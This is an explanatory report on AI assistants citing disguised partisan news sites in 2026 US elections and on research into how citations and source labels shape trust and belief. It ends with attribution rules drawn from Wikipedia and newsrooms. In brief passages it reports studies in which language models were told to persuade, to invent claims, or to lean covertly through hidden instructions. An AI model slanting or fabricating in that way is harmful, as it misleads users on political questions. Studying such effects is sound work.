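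The 48.2% figure is also a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter these sites. NewsGuard probably wrote its prompts around subjects that the twelve sites cover. If so, it tested whether chatbots avoid such a site when one is available, and a random sample of election questions would probably give a much lower figure. The finding about labels depends less on how the prompts were chosen. Of the 81 answers that cited a disguised site, 80 did not mention the site's politics.

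Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the progressive networks publishing much more often during the period. That's plausible, but a proper test would divide each side's citations by the number of relevant articles it had published. The number of sites clearly doesn't explain the gap, or Metric Media's huge network would have put the right ahead.

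NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Novaknown notes that *Politico* did not independently replicate the audit. *Newsguard Wants to Empower AI Censorship* (2026), a Breitbart article carried by the Star News Network, accuses the company of running a blacklist against conservative media and of rating Chinese state outlets above some centre-right American ones. The audit is more embarrassing for progressive networks, which is some evidence against the suspicion that NewsGuard favours the left. However, NewsGuard chose the twelve sites, and a different twelve could have given a different balance.

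### Lookalikes in Alaska

Groups on both sides of Alaska's Senate race, between the Republican incumbent Dan Sullivan and the Democrat Mary Peltola, run websites posing as news outlets. American Independent Media, a progressive publisher, runs *The Alaska Independent*, whose web address dates from 30 May 2026. One Nation, a group that works with the Senate Republicans' main campaign fund, runs *The Alaska Navigator*. In August, the *Juneau Independent*, an actual local newspaper, reported who ran both sites. It also had to explain that it was unrelated to the similarly named *Alaska Independent*.

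*Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*, from the left-leaning newsletter Popular Information, examines the *Navigator*, whose slogan is "independent news covering the Last Frontier". One unsigned article on the site credits Sullivan with leading efforts against fentanyl trafficking. Its only evidence is his vote for a 2025 bill that 84 senators supported. He did not sponsor the bill and was not an original co-sponsor. The site names One Nation as its owner in small, faint type at the bottom of the page. One Nation did not immediately respond to the newsletter's request for comment.

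The fentanyl article shows why naming a source can do harm if the assistant doesn't also say who is behind it. The sentence "Sullivan has led efforts against fentanyl trafficking, the *Alaska Navigator* reports" makes a claim from a group that is trying to re-elect Sullivan look like newspaper reporting. A reader would be better off with no source named, because they could then see that the claim was unsupported.

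### The Kalamazoo Beacon

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes how the US public broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT in October which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan, and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* presents itself as a source of reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but NPR found that all 16 stories it had published were about McCann.

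Those stories can't support ChatGPT's answer even if they are entirely true, because the answer ranks candidates by how detailed their plans are and the *Beacon* covers only McCann. A check of the answer against the cited page might well miss this, since the page presumably does set out a plan.

The *Beacon* is one of ten such sites, each of which promotes a single Democrat in a competitive House race. Each candidate is also the only subject of a second site, which publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for them. The security firm VisionHeight identified a wider group of 37 sites, including these ten. Most of the candidates in that group are Democrats, though some are running for nonpartisan posts such as judgeships. ChatGPT cited the network in 19, or about half, of its responses to NPR. NPR could not find out who runs the network, and the groups it contacted either denied involvement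 or did not reply.

### The Ballot Brief

The *Washington Post* investigated a different kind of site, an election reference guide called the Ballot Brief. The technologist Werdmuller (2026) quotes the main results in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*. ChatGPT cited the guide in 22% of its answers to election questions and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but by the *Post*'s second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief.

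One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, controls the site and builds it with AI. He was most recently chief marketing officer of Rumble, a video service popular on the right. Werdmuller thinks this background should make people wary, but he calls the rightward skew only "potential". The errors the *Post* found look careless rather than slanted. The site merged two Californian candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and gave several House members the wrong committee roles. It also credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this error to the *Post*.

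The evidence against the Ballot Brief mostly concerns its reliability, whereas the complaint about the *Beacon* and the *Navigator* is that they hide which side they support. A warning about political leaning would not have helped a user who wanted to know Husted's record.

### Why assistants pick these pages

An assistant that searches for a House candidate's views on housing costs may find very little. The candidate's own site will have something, and a local newspaper may have covered a debate, but many papers have closed and others block AI companies. In 2024 NewsGuard found that 67% of top news sites asked AI chatbots not to access them. A partisan site that publishes a free page on the subject therefore has few competitors.

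Researchers call a lack of authoritative reporting on a topic a data void. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* gives a recent example. In October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers connected the video to a Russian group. The next morning, before there was much authoritative reporting on the accusation, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview were repeating it. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. Google and Microsoft did not respond to NewsGuard's questions.

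How search tools match text probably helps the lookalikes too. A page about one candidate and one issue closely matches a question about both. A newspaper's report on the whole race may contain better information, but much of its text is about other things. Networks that publish often also have more pages that might match, and more of those pages will be recent.

An assistant that receives a web address, a title and some text has little reason to doubt that a site called the *Kalamazoo Beacon* is a newspaper. Dai and colleagues showed that models give weight to the names of outlets they know. These investigations did not test whether models also give some weight to invented names that sound like newspapers, though the Russian sites' success in 2024 suggests that they do.

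Ordinary search engines may be no better at this. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a separate project with NewsGuard, compared chatbots with search engines on false claims from foreign governments. Chatbots failed less often, and the two cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly similar rates. But an assistant can present an unfamiliar site's claim as the answer, while a page of search results shows that site next to several others.

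### Elections and policy questions

All three investigations used questions about elections, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to policy questions. Decades of research and thousands of articles discuss whether rent caps reduce construction, so an assistant answering that question would be unlikely to pick up a handful of new sites. The risk is greater for policy questions that few people write about, such as a county's zoning proposal or a bill in a state legislature.

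The sites do publish on policy, usually to help a candidate. *Iowa Voice*, another of One Nation's six sites, ran a story claiming that the federal estate tax threatens family farms. Popular Information points out that the tax affects only 0.3% of farms and that the story quotes no farmers. An assistant asked about the estate tax in general would find plenty of better material, but it might not if asked how the tax affects farm succession in Iowa. Metric Media's sites have also promoted the interests of advocacy groups and corporate clients, according to Interlochen Public Radio.

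### What an assistant could check

Some of these sites identify their owners, but a reader has to look for the information. One Nation's name is at the foot of the *Navigator*'s page. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes a set of conservative sites, including *The Angeleno* and the *Keystone Courier*, that were identified in their privacy policies as projects of a company called Lincoln Media. An assistant could open these pages in seconds, but it would have to seek them out, because the passage its search tool returns is unlikely to include the owner's name. It may also have to research the owner, because a reader can learn almost nothing from some names, such as Star Spangled Media LLC, which is openly listed as the owner of the *Morning Mirror*, a site Columbia Journalism Review examined.

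Funding is harder to establish. News sites are generally exempt from the rules on campaign speech and financial disclosure, as Bangor Daily News' *The partisan sites fueling attack ads* (2020) explains, and the law does not require One Nation to name its donors. Columbia Journalism Review's *The non-profits and PACs that spent $14 million* traced money from conservative donors' organisations to Metric Media by investigating financial disclosures covering 2021 and 2022, which an assistant can't do in the middle of a conversation. A site not disclosing its funding doesn't prove much either, since plenty of honest small newspapers don't publish their accounts.

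A site's other articles are probably the best quick evidence. All 16 stories on the *Beacon*'s list were about the same man. The *Morning Mirror* listed no staff, had no bylines, published sporadically and often reused text from candidates' own websites. However, padding can hide narrow coverage. One Nation's *Peach State Post* reprinted the full text of a story by 11Alive, an Atlanta news outlet, and presented it as its own.

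A site's age is useful mainly in combination with other signs, because real news outlets can be new too. Site operators can also fake it. The *Navigator*'s web address was registered in March 2026, but the site carries an article dated January. Its source code shows that somebody added the article with a tool for generating dummy content. An assistant that judged the site's age by its oldest article instead of its registration record would get it wrong.

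The most valuable check is whether an independent outlet confirms the claim, because this works even when the publisher is unknown. It would have caught the accusation against Talarico, and probably the one about Husted. The outlets also have to be independent of each other. The *Beacon* and its companion opinion site may agree about McCann, but both are part of the same campaign effort. An assistant that counts matching pages without checking who runs them could mistake one network's repeated claim for agreement among independent sources.

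Repeating these checks for every page in every answer would waste time. A search provider could check each publisher once and include the result with the page, as it already does with the title and date. Someone would then have to keep the records current and handle complaints from publishers.

### Leaving the sites out or labelling them

The case for leaving disguised sites out is that users lose very little. Anything the *Beacon* reports about McCann's plans should be on his campaign site, which is just as partisan but openly so. Labeling disguised sites instead would also require the assistant to notice that a site needs a label, which happened once in 81 opportunities in the NewsGuard audit.

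The main argument against blocking these sites is that somebody has to decide which ones count. For example, people disagree about Courier Newsroom, a network of outlets that the Democratic operative Tara McGowan founded. *Dem 'Fake News' Op Expands to 9 More States Ahead of Midterms*, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, calls it a fake news operation and notes that the media reporter Brian Stelter has called it pink slime. McGowan told Fortune (2022) that NewsGuard was wrong to group Courier with such sites and that its purpose was to inform people who were being flooded with disinformation. A company that blocks Courier takes a side in that dispute without users seeing it. If it labels Courier instead, users can at least see the label and disagree with it.

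Lists also lag behind new sites. *The Alaska Independent* had been registered for ten weeks, a large part of a campaign, when the *Juneau Independent* reported on it. And a partisan site can be right, or be the first to publish an important document.

Most of these objections are to excluding sites for being partisan, and they have much less force against a narrower rule covering only sites that hide who runs them. That rule treats an outlet that prominently states its owner and politics as an ordinary partisan source, which an assistant can cite with a description. A site that conceals this information is a poor basis for any factual claim, so an assistant would cite it only when the site itself is the subject or when it links to an original document the assistant can open. An assistant would then judge Courier by what it tells readers about itself, which is easier to determine than whether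 it is a real newsroom.

Excluding the site leaves a gap in the answer, and in a data void there may be no good source to fill it. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that chatbots should flag limited or thinly sourced information, as many search engines do. For the question about Michigan's 4th district, an assistant could take each candidate's proposals from that candidate's own site, name the site as the source, and tell the user if it found no independent comparison.

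## How do citations and source labels affect readers' trust and beliefs?

Naming a source, or telling users who runs it, helps only if they notice and respond. They might change how much they trust the answer or what they think about the policy, and one can change without the other. A tenant who learns that a forecast comes from a landlords' association may call the answer biased and still conclude from it that a rent cap would reduce building. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate an answer, and belief by comparing people's views of a policy before and after they read something, or with the views of people who didn't read it.

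### Citations raise trust a little

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some who saw citations, the researchers replaced the relevant links with links from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages.

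Trust ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five, so a single citation produced most of the gain. With demographic differences held constant, relevant citations added 0.39 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.57), and random ones added 0.27 points less. The paper's abstract says that even random citations increased trust, but the paper estimates that they added only 0.13 points compared with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

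It isn't clear that readers reacted to the random links. Participants saw only bracketed numbers unless they moved the mouse over one, which showed a web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about one in ten. If the links' relevance made no difference to trust in the unchecked answers, trust in the checked ones would have to fall by nearly three points to lower the average by 0.27. Checked answers with random links averaged 7.55, which is far too high for a drop that large. Most of the gap between relevant and random links probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups.

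Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults and nine questions. Five questions came from policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime and whether higher taxes on the wealthy raise more revenue. Everyone read the same answers, taken from Google's AI Overviews, and the researchers varied only the presentation. The trust score averages five ratings, including accuracy, completeness and bias, on a scale from 1 to 7.

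| Change to the AI answer | Effect on trust | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reference links | +0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Presenting it as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| Explaining how AI search works | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| Colouring claims to show which have support and which face conflicting evidence | −0.16 | −0.20 to −0.12 |

An effect of 0.09 is very small, equivalent to one reader in eleven moving up by one point. The effect of links was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, those about jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police and government policy on inflation. It was not significant for gun control, immigration, healthcare or taxes, though an effect this small is hard to detect on a single question.

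Li and Aral also report that links raise trust even when they are invalid. They tested this by replacing one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one and leaving the others alone. Trust fell by 0.02 points (interval −0.05 to 0.01), which could be chance. So readers apparently miss one bad link among several good ones, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they would trust an answer with only bad links.

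The last row of the table matters most for contested questions. Trust fell when the answer marked some claims as supported and others as disputed, and it fell by a further 0.34 points when the answer marked only the disputed ones. An assistant that shows which claims are disputed may therefore seem less trustworthy than one that hides this, even if it is the better guide. A company that tuned its product to raise trust ratings would have a reason to remove the marks.

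People's choices between answers also suggest that they favour answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from the website whose data Yang used, and found that answers with more citations tended to win. In a closer look at about 800 conversations, citations unrelated to the claim beside them predicted winning almost as well as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no detectable effect.

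These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. The votes also measure preference rather than trust. Yang found that when both answers cited news, the number of citations no longer predicted which one won, and neither did the outlets' political leaning or quality. Users did seem to care somewhat about the kind of site. Answers that cited social media or community blogs were more likely to win, while those that cited Wikipedia were more likely to lose, perhaps because encyclopedia articles are long and poorly suited to questions about recent events.

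### Few people open the links

Estimates of how often people look at sources depend heavily on the setting. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), Chapekis and Lieb of the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults for a month. People clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

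People check references more often in experiments, where they know their judgments are being studied. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to assess the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Even with that instruction, the students hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked about 12%, the highest rates of the nine. Their average satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5 for most systems. The sample is too small to estimate the rates precisely, but the low figures fit the other evidence.

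In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, men, liberals and city dwellers checked citations more than others did. Participants who saw five citations were more likely to check at least one during the session (59 of 101) than those who saw one (24 of 96).

People who checked a citation gave the answer lower ratings. Ding and colleagues interpret this as people checking when they are already suspicious, based on a theory that treats trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. The results can't rule out that looking at the links caused the suspicion. However, people who checked a random link did not trust the next few answers any less, which would be odd if the discovery had alarmed them. Li and Aral similarly found that participants trusted the first answer no less if it contained a bad link, even though they spent the most time on that answer and clicked the most there. Participants with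 links spent about six seconds longer on each question.

A disclosure at the foot of a linked page, like the *Navigator*'s, will therefore reach very few readers.

### Facts change beliefs, including wrong ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of political persuasion by AI, did not vary sources, but it gives a sense of how much persuasion source labels would have to counteract. In the study, 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to persuade them. Compared with a control group, the conversation moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than the simple instructions.

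Across the sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The extra claims were often less accurate. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The errors themselves don't seem to have increased persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing.

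In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained a month later. The level of detail in a single answer may also affect how much beliefs change. Wu and Jobanputra (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested answers on 304 people and found the largest overall changes in belief after detailed answers that expressed medium confidence.

An ordinary assistant isn't trying to persuade anyone, so the sizes of these effects don't apply directly to it. But advocacy reports are full of numbers, and an assistant that summarizes one as a paragraph of figures gives readers the kind of text that persuaded people here.

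Slant can also influence people without false claims. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to lean liberal, hidden instructions to lean conservative, or neither. In one task, participants acted as a mayor and divided a budget among four services before and after consulting the model. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points (interval 2.4 to 9.0) and raised veterans' services by 5.5 (3.0 to 8.0). Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points (2.6 to 7.4) and cut public safety by 6.6 (3.9 to 9.3).

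The liberal, conservative and neutral models used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different subjects. For example, the conservative model's responses focused more on security, and the liberal model's more on fairness.

About 54% of those who talked to a slanted model recognised that it was biased, and the model seems to have influenced them as much as those who didn't. This is only weak evidence that warnings don't work, because the groups were small and the researchers did not assign people at random to notice the bias, so those who noticed may have been the people the model had pushed hardest.

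### Saying who is speaking

*Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2017) tested how source labels affect people by changing the name on a text, as researchers did with models. Policy staff in Canadian provincial government read summaries of policy research whose stated authors were randomly assigned. They found the same work more credible when it was attributed to academics than when it was attributed to a think tank or an advocacy group. The experiment measured perceived credibility, so it doesn't show whether the staff drew different conclusions about the policies.

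Labels often have much less effect on beliefs. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved support by 9.7 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on attitudes or on how accurate people thought the message was.

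*Label Over Logic* (2026) found that authorship labels affect trust. Readers gave comments an average trust rating of 3.69 when a label credited a human, 2.88 when it credited an AI and 2.71 when there was no label, with standard errors of about 0.1. In the group without labels, readers were slightly less confident about comments that contained a logical fallacy (3.79, against 3.90 for sound comments). The groups with labels showed no reliable drop. However, the drop did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.11), so the study doesn't show that labels distract readers from bad reasoning.

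An AI author is not a political opponent, of course, and people may resist arguments more strongly if their own side disagrees. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They used 48 messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 Americans. Some participants read a message with arguments and evidence, some learned that their party's leader (Donald Trump or Joe Biden) took the opposite position, some got both and some got neither. The result can be written as

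change in attitude = *m* + *c* + *i*,

where *m* is the effect of the message on its own, *c* is the effect of the leader's position on its own, and *i* is whatever changes when a person gets both. If loyalty made people deaf to the other side's arguments, *i* would cancel much of *m*. The researchers found no sign of this. The leader's position often moved people more than the message did, but the message still moved them by about as much as it would have done otherwise.

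So a person can follow a party leader and still learn from the other side's argument. But the cue in this experiment was the leader's position, and the messages did not carry an opponent's name. An assistant that says "a progressive think tank argues" attaches a partisan cue to the argument itself, which might make the argument easier to reject.

Political advertising is closer to that case, because the sponsor's name is part of the message. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, compared attack advertisements from candidates with ones from outside groups that viewers had never heard of. The unknown groups' advertisements worked better, presumably because viewers could see the candidate's motive but not the group's. Information about the group's donors removed this advantage. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) report a broadly similar effect of donor information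 in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*

The disguised sites and newly named coalitions described earlier resemble unknown advertisers. A name such as "Coalition for Housing Choice" shows readers that someone is behind the message but gives them no reason to be cautious. The advertising experiments suggest that readers need to learn about the funding before they discount the message.

*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested NewsGuard's ratings of outlets' reliability, which appeared in people's search results and social media feeds for three weeks. The study surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing data for 968 of them. On average, the ratings did not detectably change how much news people read from unreliable sites, and the researchers could rule out even small effects on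 belief in popular false claims. The heaviest readers of unreliable sites showed signs of improvement.

### Why an argument can survive its label

A label can lower trust in a source without weakening its argument, and often this is how a sensible reader should respond. If a reader can't check a claim, its value as evidence depends on whether the source would have said the same thing if the claim were false. In terms of odds,

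odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false).

In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a rent cap would sharply reduce construction. A neutral researcher might predict a sharp reduction 80% of the time if the cap would cause one and 20% of the time if it wouldn't. The prediction is four times as likely when it is true, so it should raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 80%. A landlords' association might predict a sharp reduction 95% of the time if the cap would cause one and 80% of the time if it wouldn't. Its prediction is only about 1.2 times as likely when it is true, so it should raise the estimate only to 54%. Without a source label, the reader might give the association's prediction as much weight as the researcher's and become far too confident.

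The association may also make an argument, for instance that an owner whose repair costs rise faster than the permitted rent has a reason to sell. Readers can follow this argument for themselves, and its quality doesn't depend on who makes it. They can trust the association's word less and still accept its reasoning. Trust ratings would then fall while opinions hardly changed, which some researchers might mistake for a failure of the label.

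The separation is rarely this complete. The argument about repair costs depends on how fast those costs are rising, and most readers will trust the association on that. A sound argument can also leave something out, and a label gives readers a reason to look for omissions. The association is unlikely to mention, for instance, that former tenants might buy some of the homes that owners sell.

The same arithmetic shows that a label can make a source more persuasive. If the association admits that a cap would not reduce construction, the reader should take that seriously, because the association has an interest in saying the opposite. Assuming that it always reports one result or the other, the percentages above imply that it would admit this 20% of the time if there were no reduction and 5% of the time if there were. The ratio is again 4, so the admission is as strong as the neutral researcher's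 report. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2017) found that corrections of the false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" worked best when they came from a Republican politician, who had no political interest in defending the reform. An assistant that reports such a concession without saying who made it leaves out most of what makes it persuasive.

### When a label makes people dismiss sound evidence

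Readers are wrong to discount a source because of which side it is on while ignoring whether it is right. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans that produced this reaction. Each participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

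Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the other party. A stronger warning also described the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The table shows how far agreement with the rejected belief fell on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Before the conversation | Fall in agreement | Persuasion lost (95% interval) |
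|---|---|---|
| No message | 1.20 | – |
| Warning about training sources | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Stronger warning | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who abandoned the belief, from 34% to 22%. The researchers assigned the warnings at random and gave the model the same instructions each time, so its opening arguments should have been no worse for the people who received the stronger warning. Democrats and Republicans read opposite warnings about the same model, which can't both have been good guides to its accuracy, yet the effect was similar in both parties.

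A third message said that AI models have biases, which their makers try to correct, but did not say which side these biases favour. People who read it were significantly easier to persuade than people who read either party warning. So the suggestion that ChatGPT belonged to the other side reduced persuasion more than the mention of bias did.

People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more than the control group, so they had apparently understood the case well enough to look for objections. The message still had about 72% of its normal effect on them, which fits the finding by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand that arguments still persuade people when they conflict with party loyalty. Unlike in that study, though, the cue did weaken the message. One explanation is that participants here had just learned something unflattering about the speaker, whereas people who learn a party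 leader's position learn nothing about who wrote the argument.

Some of this resistance may reflect people's values rather than a dismissal of evidence. For example, someone who resists ChatGPT's case against rent control may care more about the security of current tenants.

Ratings of news can provoke the same partisan reaction. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants judged headlines that came with a credibility assessment from either ChatGPT or Ground News, a company that labels the political leaning of news outlets. Both raised the headlines' perceived accuracy on average. But participants discounted Ground News's assessments when the headline didn't match their politics, while ChatGPT's assessments worked about equally well whether it matched or not. The analysis included more than 15,000 ratings, and this difference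 was very unlikely to be due to chance.

Participants may have seen ChatGPT as more neutral, though that advantage could disappear if people come to see assistants as partisan. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) gives some reason to think it wouldn't disappear entirely. Its chatbots had a set political ideology and checked true and false headlines, and they shifted trust in both whether or not they shared the user's politics. The chatbot's politics mattered only for politically distant headlines, where an ideologically distant chatbot raised trust less than a moderate one did.

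These results suggest that a label is most likely to backfire when it identifies only a source's political side. "A left-wing think tank" gives a conservative reader a reason to reject everything that follows, including figures copied correctly from the census. A label that describes the source's stake, such as "whose members own the buildings", is more specific. Tenants and landlords alike can use it to see which claims to doubt and which way they might be slanted. However, none of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of label.

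### From advertisements and headlines to assistants

Much of the evidence on labels comes from settings that differ from a conversation with an assistant. An attack advertisement lasts half a minute, is about a candidate and comes openly from someone who wants the viewer's vote. People who ask an assistant about rent caps chose the subject, can ask follow-up questions, such as who paid for a study, and may have no firm view yet. One guess is that they may therefore pay more attention to a description of the source than a television viewer would.

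An assistant's answer also has two speakers, the assistant and the source it cites. When an assistant writes that a landlords' association expects a third fewer homes, readers may discount the association, or they may assume that the assistant found the forecast good enough to repeat. A label on an advertisement doesn't have to compete with such an apparent endorsement. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* found that people accepted ChatGPT's judgement even about headlines they were inclined to reject, which suggests that the endorsement could be powerful.

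NewsGuard's ratings appeared as small icons next to links, and people could ignore them. A description inside the sentence is much harder to miss, so the icons' failure doesn't show that in-text descriptions would fail, though it is a reason not to rely on badges beside a list of sources.

The experiments on AI answers have the opposite limitation, because none of them changed how an answer described a source it cited. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral varied whether links were present and whether they worked, and DiGiuseppe and Robison described the assistant itself. Researchers could test source descriptions by showing people three versions of the same answer about rent caps. One would state the association's forecast as fact beside a link, another would credit it to the association by name, and a third would also note that the association's members own the buildings. Researchers would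 need to measure trust in the answer, belief in the forecast and support for the cap separately, since a good label should mainly affect belief in the forecast.

Such an experiment would need about 2,500 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in support for the cap between two versions, if people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale. Ding and colleagues had about 100 people for each number of citations.

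## When should a claim be credited to its source?

An assistant has to credit some claims so that readers can tell a landlords' association's forecast from a census count, but crediting every claim would make last year's rent figures look like a matter of opinion. Wikipedia's editors face the same choice when they write about disputed subjects. Their rules are a good starting point because editors, like assistants, mostly summarise what other people have published.

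### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's neutrality policy, in its 2024 wording, treats opinions, disputed assertions and uncontested facts differently. Editors may not state an opinion in the encyclopedia's own voice. They credit it in the text to whoever holds it or, where justified, describe it as a widespread view. In the policy's example, an article shouldn't call genocide evil, but it may report that a named person has called it "the epitome of human evil". The rule applies to value judgements even when hardly any reader would disagree with them.

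If reliable sources make contradictory factual assertions, editors treat those assertions as opinions rather than facts. The disagreement has to be among reliable sources, because otherwise a trade association could make any inconvenient figure count as disputed by denying it.

Editors also may not present a fact as an opinion. If no reliable source contests a statement, they state it directly and put the source in a footnote. They shouldn't write "according to one newspaper, the sky is blue", because the attribution suggests that somebody reputable disagrees.

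Sometimes an editor can avoid the problem by replacing a biased statement with the specific facts behind it. In the policy's example, "John Doe is the best baseball player" can become a statement that he had the highest batting average in the major leagues from 2003 to 2006. People may still argue about whether he was the best, but not about his average. Similarly, "the cap is harsh" can become "the cap limits increases to 2% a year", so readers can judge it for themselves. The choice of fact can still carry a slant. An opponent of the cap might cite the 2% limit, while a supporter might cite the 30% rise in rents before it.

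An assistant will find these rules harder to apply than a group of editors who argue with one another. Whether sources seem to disagree depends on which ones the assistant has read. The news outlets that assistants cite lean left on most measures, so a statistic that conservative economists dispute could easily look uncontested. An assistant can reduce this risk by searching for the best criticism of a politically convenient statistic before stating it as fact.

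### "Many people think" and "claims"

Wikipedia's editors object to phrases such as "many people think" because they look like attribution but leave out which people, and how many. Readers therefore can't check the claim or allow for the speaker's interests. Wikipedia's policy permits "most people think" only if at least one published survey supports it.

Language models often state a source's opinion as fact. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's document tool NotebookLM questions about collections of up to 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. Some answers used "is seen as" without saying who held that view. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one statement that the documents didn't support. Few of these errors involved invented names or numbers. More often, the model added its own interpretation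 or dropped the attribution, so that a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Hagar and colleagues call this "attribution drift". One person coded all the answers, and 40 is too few to estimate a rate, but the study shows that the error occurs on a contested policy question.

The choice of verb can also favour one side. Wikipedia doesn't ban any words, but its policy warns that "claim" can make a speaker sound untrustworthy and suggests "said" instead. The slant comes mostly from using different verbs for each side. "The union claims that rents have risen, but the landlords' association points out that wages have too" favours the landlords even if both statements are true, since "points out" implies that what follows is correct. "Admits" suggests that the speaker would rather have kept quiet. "Said" has no such effect, and more specific verbs are fine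 when they describe what somebody did, as when a statistics office estimates or a party promises. A writer can check for slant by swapping the two sides' verbs and seeing whether the sentence now seems to favour the other side.

### How newsrooms differ

News organisations name sources in the text more often than Wikipedia does. Reuters tells its journalists to give a source for every statement unless it is an established fact or clearly in the public domain. Under the BBC's guidelines, journalists should normally attribute claims they can't corroborate. The Associated Press asks its reporters to name sources in full and include enough detail to show why they are credible.

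A Wikipedia editor mainly asks whether reliable sources disagree about a claim, while a journalist asks whether the newsroom can stand behind it. These tests give different answers when only one organisation has looked into something. Suppose only the landlords' association has counted how many owners sold their properties last year. Nobody contradicts the count, because nobody else has made one, but a reporter would still write "the association says". An assistant should do the same, since it can't check with the owners, and the absence of a rival figure is weak evidence that this one is right. Wikipedia editors may also credit the association, because they name the source in the text when its reliability is doubtful, according to Wikipedia's essay *Who to attribute in-text*.

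### Deciding about one sentence

Combining Wikipedia's rules with the newsroom habit gives a procedure that an assistant could apply to each sentence of an answer:

1. Split the sentence if it makes more than one claim. "The unfair cap reduced construction by 10%" contains a value judgement and an estimate.
2. If no evidence could settle the claim, treat it as a value judgement. Credit it to the people who hold it, or replace it with the facts behind it.
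3. If the claim is about what will happen or what a policy would do, treat it as a forecast. Credit it to the forecaster and keep the range, the conditions and the date.
4. If reliable sources disagree about the claim, or if it rests only on a source with a stake in the answer, credit it and report what others have found.
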